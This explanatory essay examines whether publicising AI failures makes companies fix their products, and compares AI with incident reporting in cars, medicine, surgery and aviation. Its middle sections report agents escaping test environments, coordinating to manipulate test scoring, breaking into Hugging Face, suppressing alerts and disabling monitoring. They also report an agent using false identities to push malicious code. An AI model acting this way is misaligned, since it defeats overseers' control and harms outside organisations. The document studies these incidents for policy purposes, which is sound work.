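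Even the five genuine responses contained little that another developer could use. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of its release, a vice-president wrote a blog post about what the company hoped to learn. A security firm published an incident report after one of its robots collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot was producing inaccurate historical pictures and said it was working on the problem. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they would do differently.

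The researchers also looked for circumstances that made a response more likely. Companies that had both built and deployed the system did not seem more likely to respond, even though they had nobody else to blame. They accounted for 45% of all incidents in the database but only 16 (33%) of the 48 with a tagged response. An even spread would give about 22, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no response from the developer in any incident where another business had deployed a large technology company's language model.

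Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system, mostly deepfakes, made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Those responses came from the rest of society. For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and legislators promised new laws. So some of the strongest public reactions came where no company could be identified to correct its product.

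Companies' responses also seemed to depend on the victim's power and the law. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation, but after Tay insulted the public it offered only the blog post. *From Incidents to Insights* found seven incidents with tagged responses in which a company had harmed the users of a system it both built and ran. In three of them, public authorities held the company to account, for example under existing trading or data law. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature. The paper concludes that a sufficiently powerful company can withstand the exposure of a shameful incident. This is plausible, but it rests on a few cases from a database that depends on what the press covered.

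A company that says nothing may still fix its product. Of the three companies in *Gender Shades*, Face++ appeared to be the least responsive, at least in English-language sources, yet it improved the most for darker-skinned women. IBM was quick to publicise its progress and improved the least. The five responses in the database are therefore weak evidence of how often companies fix their products. The small number of responses is more of a problem for other developers, who cannot learn from a fault that a company fixes without saying so.

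The two studies' findings are compatible. Anyone could measure the fault in the face-analysis products, the companies could fix it fairly cheaply, and customers could switch to a rival that scored better. Customers can't use a news story about a chatbot's racist output to compare products in this way, and the company can wait until the press loses interest. Advocates who want a product fixed would probably do better to publish a repeatable test of several companies' products than to publicise a single embarrassing case.

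### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system that no customer had bought failed. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI, which had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

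OpenAI had been testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, METR concluded that the agents were working together to manipulate the test's scoring. METR cautioned that some activity had gone unrecorded and that it had used other AI agents to help read the very large logs.

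The direct damage seems to have been limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with tests of this kind. But the agents broke into another company without being told to, which is much closer to what people fear about loss of control than a misread photograph is.

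OpenAI published an account on 26 August and called the breach a "warning shot". It said it was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting their internet access, tightening security around the files that contain its models and increasing its monitoring. It had also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes new training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK) reports that by October, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company, it was also reviewing its models' activity more widely and had notified the affected organisations.

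Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, separately from the advocacy groups. Much of what is publicly known about other incidents comes from his complaint, which no court has yet tested. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", published information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

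### What publicity added

OpenAI had good reasons to tighten its security even if the public had never heard of the breach. The agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's, and a company that sells AI to businesses can't let its test systems attack other firms. Hugging Face had also discovered the intrusion itself and could have demanded changes in private. Most of the technical repairs would therefore probably have happened without publicity, though perhaps more slowly.

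Publicity is a more likely cause of the detailed reports. The breach was already public when OpenAI spoke, so silence would have left others to explain it. The company also had to persuade customers and officials that it understood what had happened, which an independent investigation helps to do and an internal repair doesn't. But the victim started this publicity. Advocates spread the news and drew conclusions from it, though journalists would still have covered an attack by hundreds of AI agents on a well-known company if advocates had stayed silent.

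OpenAI's conduct before July offers some evidence of how a company handles failures that outsiders don't know about. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping from the test environment, CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models had accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If these allegations are true, the earlier incidents did not lead to repairs good enough to prevent the July breach. That would suggest that knowing about a failure privately is sometimes not enough to make a company fix it. But the July breach was probably also much more serious than the earlier incidents, so severity alone could explain why OpenAI responded to it so much more strongly.

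OpenAI's records might answer the question better. If the figures in the complaint are right, about a third of the incidents became public. An investigator could pair these with private incidents of similar severity and compare how quickly and thoroughly the company dealt with each. This would be more informative than comparing Amazon with IBM, because all the incidents would come from the same company. The investigator would need the details that Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide.

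Publicity may also affect how much companies disclose in future. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company lawyer could conclude that publishing less is safest. But Bonta also criticises OpenAI for disclosing too little, so secrecy carries legal risk too, and companies might respond by disclosing either more or less.

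### Better containment and safer agents

Most of the repairs OpenAI listed in August were ways to contain agents. A stronger barrier can prevent a repeat of a breach without changing an agent's tendency to cheat on a test or look for a way around the barrier. The training exercises Kovacs described do target the agents' behaviour, but only their willingness to take instructions from one another, so an agent that ignores the others might still break out on its own.

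The complaint describes a similar case. On 20 September, after OpenAI had announced its improvements, an agent allegedly escaped from its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring detected this within minutes, which suggests that part of the repair had worked. But nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. This matches the pattern in the earlier audit, since OpenAI had improved on the publicised fault but a related one remained.

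The underlying problem could become harder. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites a research report in which OpenAI found that models become more difficult to supervise as they become more capable. If that continues, containment that was adequate for the July agents might not be enough for their successors, and the company would have to keep improving its safeguards just to stay as safe. Counting the repairs completed since the breach would not show whether the safeguards were improving fast enough.

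OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint is convenient for OpenAI, but the history of face analysis lends it some support. Buolamwini and Gebru put three companies through the same test, which gave each company a score to improve and competitors to match. An outside team could do something similar for agents by running several developers' systems in the same sealed environment, recording how often each tried to get out, and repeating the test after the companies had had time to respond. The first round should include every company that the team might later want to use for comparison.

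## Where has reporting failures made other products safer, in public or in confidence?

AI companies have faced this kind of publicity for only a few years, too short a time to show its lasting effects. Cars, medicines, surgery and aviation have much longer records. Critics or governments exposed failures in cars, medicines and surgery to the public, with mixed results. Air crashes are investigated in public too, but people in aviation can also report their mistakes in confidence, and several AI researchers want to copy that confidential reporting.

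### Cars

In 1965 Ralph Nader, an American lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of neglecting known ways to protect people in a crash. In the first chapter he blamed the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension for drivers losing control. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee. That September the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The first standards took effect in 1968 and required seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact.

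Nader's main example was weaker than his general case. Government tests published in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled at least as well as some comparable cars. But the law covered every new car, so its benefits didn't depend on whether he was right about the Corvair.

American road deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, and from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019. The rate fell by around 4% a year in the period before the 1966 law and 3% a year after it. The later fall is often credited to the law, but roads, drivers and hospitals were improving in both periods, so the trend alone isn't enough to tell what the law achieved.

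The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that safety regulation had saved no lives overall. He used data from the years before regulation to predict how many people would have died without it, and the actual number was about the same. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died. He thought drivers were less careful because they felt safer.

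Later researchers mostly found a much smaller offset. Graham and Garber (1984) showed that modest changes to the form of Peltzman's equation changed his result to a substantial saving of lives. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied mandatory seat belt laws and found no significant evidence that belted drivers put others at greater risk. In 2015 the federal road safety agency estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. The agency mainly compared how often people survived crashes in cars with and without each device, so its figure would miss extra crashes caused by bolder driving. The figure also includes devices manufacturers fitted voluntarily. Even after a large reduction for both, the standards probably saved a great many lives.

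Nader's book had some unusual advantages. Nearly 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, engineers already knew several remedies, and General Motors had caused a scandal. Critics of AI have had scandals to point to as well, but nobody has a remedy comparable to the seat belt for a system that escapes from its test environment.

### Medicines

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. At least 10,000 babies were born with malformed limbs or other serious injuries. In mid-November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company privately that he suspected the drug. Despite his warning, Grünenthal kept selling it until a Sunday newspaper reported his suspicion later that month, and then withdrew it almost at once.

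Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration repeatedly asked its American distributor for better evidence of safety. The story still caused an uproar when the *Washington Post* reported it in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a drug bill that had been struggling for support. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to tell the government about side effects they learned of later.

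Critics of the law pointed to patients who went without useful drugs. The number of new medicines reaching Americans each year fell by more than half, and Peltzman (1973) calculated that patients had lost more from this than they gained from avoiding useless drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that British patients had received several valuable medicines years before Americans did, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". Defenders replied that the decline had started before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. A review of about 3,400 products approved under the old rules found roughly 1,000 of them ineffective, so some of the missing drugs would not have helped patients.

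Delays in getting new drugs to patients did some harm, though how much is still disputed. Publicity about failures was unlikely to reveal that harm, because people can identify a child injured by a drug but not a patient who would have lived if a heart drug had arrived three years sooner. AI incident databases have the same bias, since they record harm from systems that people used but not harm from the lack of a useful one.

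### Surgeons and their scores

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass operations by named hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill each patient had been. New York's adjusted death rate fell by about two-fifths between 1989 and 1992, so publishing the rates seemed to have made the operations safer.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for another explanation. A surgeon usually knows more about a patient's condition than the state's formula takes into account, so he can improve his score by turning away patients who seem sicker than the formula indicates. Comparing only patients who had surgery would miss this. Because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, the researchers used the records of elderly patients across the country who had one from 1987 to 1994, whether or not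 they had surgery. They then compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere.

After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier before their operations than expected from the trend in other states. Sicker patients were also more likely to be treated at hospitals suited to difficult cases, which was a benefit. But treatment cost more overall and results got worse, particularly for the sickest patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run. They didn't track the effects for long enough to rule out later improvement.

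Surgeons could game their scores because they chose their own patients. In the face-analysis audits, the auditors picked the photographs, so the companies could not game their scores this way. An AI developer ranked by how many of its agents escape during its own tests could likewise improve its rank by testing less often, using easier tests or looking less closely at the logs.

### How pilots report in confidence

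On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, outside Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and just missed the mountaintop. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

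The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, wanted to hear about pilots' mistakes, but pilots had good reason to keep quiet because the FAA also punishes them for mistakes. So it paid the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies below her assigned altitude. She describes what happened and why on NASA's form and puts her name and contact details on a strip at the top. Anyone else can report too, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it points to a hazard, such as a misleading chart, they can alert whoever is able to correct it. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear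 up details. NASA then returns the strip to her, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.

The analysts also remove company names (NASA, 2021) and everything else that could identify her or other people involved. They code the most useful reports for a public database and destroy the originals. The public can also read studies and a monthly newsletter of excerpts.

The stamped strip is worth having because of a promise in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA doesn't ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it finds out about the error in some other way, it may still rule that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence provided that:

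- she broke the rule by accident;
- the event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

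### What the reports have achieved

Many small repairs have followed the system's alerts, although NASA can't order anyone to act on them. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that warned pilots off a stretch of pavement. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

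NASA also credits the reports with contributing to larger changes, including a 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical stages of flight. But it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Nobody can neatly separate the effect of that equipment from that of the reports.

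The number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is either. NASA received about 400 a month in the early years and now usually gets more than 10,000, but flying has not become 25 times more dangerous. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, advice from a pilots' association, notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver. That reason is selfish, but the hazards they describe may still be real.

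There is good evidence that confidential reporting finds faults that other people then correct, but little direct evidence of how many lives this has saved. Since a missed warning can lead to the loss of an aircraft, the system probably needs to prevent very few crashes to be worthwhile.

Airlines must report crashes immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board. Its investigators can demand records and wreckage, and the board publishes its findings with the airline's name. The board is independent of the FAA and can only recommend changes. American law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to cooperate. Aviation can therefore combine public investigation with confidential reporting. Crashes are too serious and too visible to keep private, but a near miss that only the crew noticed will usually stay unknown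 unless one of them volunteers it.

### Why AI companies keep quiet

When an AI company reveals a failure, only its own reputation suffers, but its rivals also learn from the failure. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) gave this as the reason developers seldom share incidents, and warned that the public gets a skewed picture of the risks as a result. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) called the reluctance to share incidents a "classic collective action problem", made worse when a company can't trust its competitors to be equally open.

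Suppose there are four developers, and each disclosure costs the company that makes it 3 points in lost business but saves each of the others 2 points in avoided failures. If all four disclose, each loses 3 points and gains 6 from the others' disclosures, so it ends up 3 points ahead. But a company that stays silent while the other three disclose ends up 6 points ahead. Whatever the others do, a company is 3 points better off staying silent, so all four stay silent and none of them gains anything.

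A law can change this calculation by making silence worse for a company than disclosure. A company could also report anonymously through a trusted third party, which would reduce the loss of 3. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral body could collect the details under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the company's name before passing them on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report incidents and near misses in confidence to government, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed reports would receive those of other developers, so the silent company in the example would get nothing instead of 6.

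Each remedy has a weakness. A company could satisfy the reciprocity rule by reporting trivial incidents and withholding embarrassing ones. Anonymity is much harder to provide than in aviation, because thousands of pilots could have misread a given instruction but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Anyone who followed the news would recognise the source of a report that hundreds of AI agents had secretly cooperated to break into another firm.

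The aviation system also differs from most AI proposals in who reports. NASA receives reports mainly from individuals, who describe their own mistakes and want to avoid a personal penalty. Most AI proposals expect the company to report, after its lawyers have reviewed the draft. A system closer to NASA's would let an engineer at an AI laboratory report a near miss directly to an outside body, without asking her employer or risking her job.

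### The duties that now exist

Governments have mostly chosen to require reports. The rules differ in what they cover and how far they have taken effect.

| Rule | Events covered | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft or loss of control of an advanced model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
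| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; regulators can fine companies since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for systems in high-risk uses such as hiring | Serious incidents | 15 days as a rule; less for deaths and critical infrastructure | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
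| US federal practices | "Control incidents" and near misses | None fixed | Voluntary; published in October 2026 |

The legal duties mainly cover severe harm. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it would probably count under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Whether they did is open to argument.

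The federal practices cover far more. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable risk of it. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident.

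The wider definition would cover a British case from July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise with access to the open internet and some safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge, who refused to accept it. The institute found no harm and published its account on 4 August. A law that required reports only after an injury would not cover this case, though it resembles the United crew's escape in 1974.

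The voluntary incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA ask a company to tell affected parties, meet its legal duties, and then volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The practices carry no penalties, but the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, so ignoring them may count against a company in court.

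A company that follows voluntary federal guidance gets no protection comparable to what the stamped strip gives a pilot. The guidance can't stop a state from suing, and California's case against OpenAI already draws on what the company disclosed about itself. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records and protects employees who raise serious concerns, but it doesn't provide leniency for a company that reports promptly. Leniency would also be harder to justify for a large company than for a pilot, because the FAA only waives a fine or suspension for an honest mistake, while a prosecutor might have to overlook months of careless testing that harmed other people.

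Deadlines are also limited because they usually start when the company discovers the incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security firm, describes long delays in 2026. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company didn't detect it for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of its systems 84 days after it happened. The author counts about 30 incidents that four large developers disclosed between July and October, roughly half of which reached outsiders. He sells security services and relies partly on his own tally, but the delays suggest that a company could meet a 72-hour deadline and still report an incident months after it happened. The FAA's deadline is stricter in one respect, since it can also run from the date when the pilot should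 have noticed her mistake.

Even prompt reports to government may not reach the people who could use them. At a May 2026 workshop, slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished formal reports to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. The new laws mainly provide for formal reports. Six months later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work. California will publish an anonymised summary of the reports it receives only once a year, whereas the TWA crew would have needed United's warning within six weeks.

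## How do publicised failures change what the public believes and wants?

A confidential report goes to people who can correct a fault, while a public one also reaches customers and voters, who can stop using AI or back politicians who want to restrict it. Their response depends on whether they blame AI as a whole or only the system that failed, and on whether they act on their worry.

### Distrust of other systems

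Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether a failure by one AI system makes people expect failures from others. Across 13 experiments, 3,724 participants read about mistakes in public services, such as the handling of disability benefits, made by either an AI system or a human official. They then judged how likely a second AI system, or a second official, was to make a mistake. Participants generalised more from the AI system's mistake than from the official's, an effect the researchers named "algorithmic transference".

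The human comparison is needed to interpret the result, because a mistake by anyone may show that a task is difficult, which is a good reason to expect more mistakes from whoever does it next. The experiments found an additional effect for AI, which Longoni and colleagues attribute to people seeing AI systems as more alike than human beings.

Earlier, in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who watch a program make a forecasting error lose confidence in it faster than in a human who errs. This finding is narrower than transference, in which people also distrust a system that has done nothing wrong.

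Longoni and colleagues regard this as overgeneralising, and it usually is when the systems are unrelated benefits programs in different states. It is less clearly a mistake for chatbots, because many products run on the same few language models, and a dangerous answer from one can be evidence about another.

### Cruise's crash and Waymo's growth

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding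 the robotaxi business.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was running a similar service in the same city. It grew from about 10,000 rides a week in mid-2023 to 100,000 in August 2024 and more than 250,000 in spring 2025. This suggests that passengers and officials did not treat all driverless taxis alike.

Surveys of drivers also show little spillover. Every January the American Automobile Association asks whether people would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, before the crash. Three months after the crash it was 66%, and a year later it was 61%.

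This is only one comparison, and Waymo had other reasons to grow, since it opened in new areas and lost its main competitor. It also needed only a small minority of people to be willing to ride, so it could expand while most people remained afraid. A crowd burned an empty Waymo car in San Francisco in February 2024, though nobody has shown that Cruise's crash was the reason.

The findings from the experiments and the Waymo case probably both hold in their own settings. Participants in the experiments knew almost nothing about the second system except that it was also AI, whereas San Francisco residents could ride in a Waymo car or ask a friend who had. California also collected crash reports from each company separately, and Cruise's alleged concealment gave officials a reason to punish Cruise in particular. Spillover is therefore likely to be strongest where people can't tell one system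 from another. Most people would find it harder to compare two companies' AI agents than two fleets of taxis.

A campaigner who wants the public to distrust only the careless company could name it and publish comparable figures for its rivals, as the face-analysis audits did. Someone who wants all AI development to slow down might want that distrust to spread, and so prefer to write about "an AI" without naming the product.

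### Which harms people say would move them

Campaigners also have to choose which failures to publicise. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

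The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. The respondent picked the most compelling message, which raised its score, and the least compelling, which lowered its score. Making people choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where people give almost everything a high mark.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so that theme seemed to work regardless of wording. Wording mattered a great deal for mental health, where one message, a personal story about an AI therapist, scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Each theme had only three messages,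 so some of the other rankings may also reflect the wording of one message more than its subject.

MaxDiff measures only how messages compare with one another. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would never sign one. So the scores can't show how many people a message about jobs would mobilise, or whether a message about extinction would mobilise anyone.

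The survey also didn't check whether anyone acted. People often fail to do what they say they intend. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), but behaviour moved by only 0.36. Respondents in the MaxDiff survey only compared messages, and didn't state an intention in the ordinary sense. A stronger test would send different messages to randomly chosen groups and count how many people in each group sign a real petition or phone an office.

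Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give another reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A compelling message can therefore lead someone to retrain instead of writing to Congress.

The paper also includes some evidence about behaviour. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several well-publicised warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that a concrete failure can make people curious about rules when an abstract warning doesn't. But searching takes little effort, and the researchers acknowledge that search interest is volatile and doesn't necessarily lead to lasting activism. They also work in advocacy and communications,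 so an independent replication would be useful.

### Does extinction really come last?

Extinction appears to worry people much more in other surveys. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Those respondents did not have to weigh extinction against concerns about jobs or children.

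Extinction again ranks below other dangers when a survey lists several. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026, 73% said AI's growth carried a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. 65% said the same about the loss of many jobs, but only 33% about human extinction.

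*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation. In its survey, 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. People will therefore rank extinction low when asked how likely it is, but can take its severity into account when asked how concerned they are. Neither question shows which message would get more people to act.

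The 2025 message test may also be out of date. It took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and none of its six themes was hacking, which most people in the ABC poll considered a high risk. Loss of control was still an abstract idea for most respondents. Campaigners can now illustrate it with the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody knows how that would change the ranking.

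### Fear and something to do about it

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction fail partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death, but concede they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised readers' concern about it, so readers don't simply dismiss such messages.

Research on other campaigns, mostly about health, suggests that frightening people doesn't usually backfire. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Messages designed to frighten people changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, compared with milder messages or none. This is a modest effect, meaning that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would respond more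 favourably than one who didn't about 58% of the time. The paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked about twice as well when they also told people that they could do something about the danger (0.43 standard deviations, against 0.21 without such advice). *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and that measured behaviour. In those, a stronger threat changed what people did only if they also believed they could deal with the danger. The reviews disagree about whether fear alone achieves anything, partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues counted changes in attitude as well as in behaviour. Both imply that campaigners who warn people of a danger should also tell them what they can do about it.

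It's harder to give people suitable advice about AI than about smoking. A smoker who quits protects his own lungs, and he can tell whether he has quit. But a voter who writes to a senator about AI has a tiny chance of changing the law, and the law may not prevent the harm. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), expected self-driving trucks to take over his route. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

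The health studies might therefore overstate what fear can do for AI-risk advocacy, but they still suggest a practical improvement. A story about agents that broke into a company could end with the date of a committee vote and the phone number of the local member's office, instead of a general warning that AI is out of control. Readers would have an easy first step, though they might doubt it would work. In the ABC poll, 49% of Americans said they trusted neither party to handle AI.

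### The polls after the agent breaches

The breaches of 2026 got far more attention than an ordinary incident, which makes them a natural case to examine. By autumn, American opinion of AI was negative. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll on 8 October in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast". In the ABC poll a few days later, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

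Opinion of AI was already negative before July, so these figures alone don't show that the breaches changed it. In April, 54% of the 1,001 registered voters in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* had an unfavourable view of AI. Measuring a change requires asking the same question, or at least a similar one, before and after. Quinnipiac had asked about AI in a March poll of 1,397 adults, also published as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* compares a poll of 3,526 registered voters that ended on 5 October with one from August 2025. Earlier polls on the pace of development are available from February, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and from May, by YouGov (2026).

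| View of AI | Pollster | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| It could get out of control and risk humankind's future (voters) | Reuters/Ipsos | About 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October) |
| It is developing too fast | Pew Research Center, YouGov, Associated Press-NORC | 63% (Pew, February), 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) |

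None of these measures rose after the breaches. The first had risen by 11 points, but only before the end of March. Some of that increase came from people who previously had no opinion. Their share fell by 7 points over the same period, while the share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4. The second measure has barely changed for years. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* reported a figure of 61% for a similar question put to 4,415 adults in May 2023.

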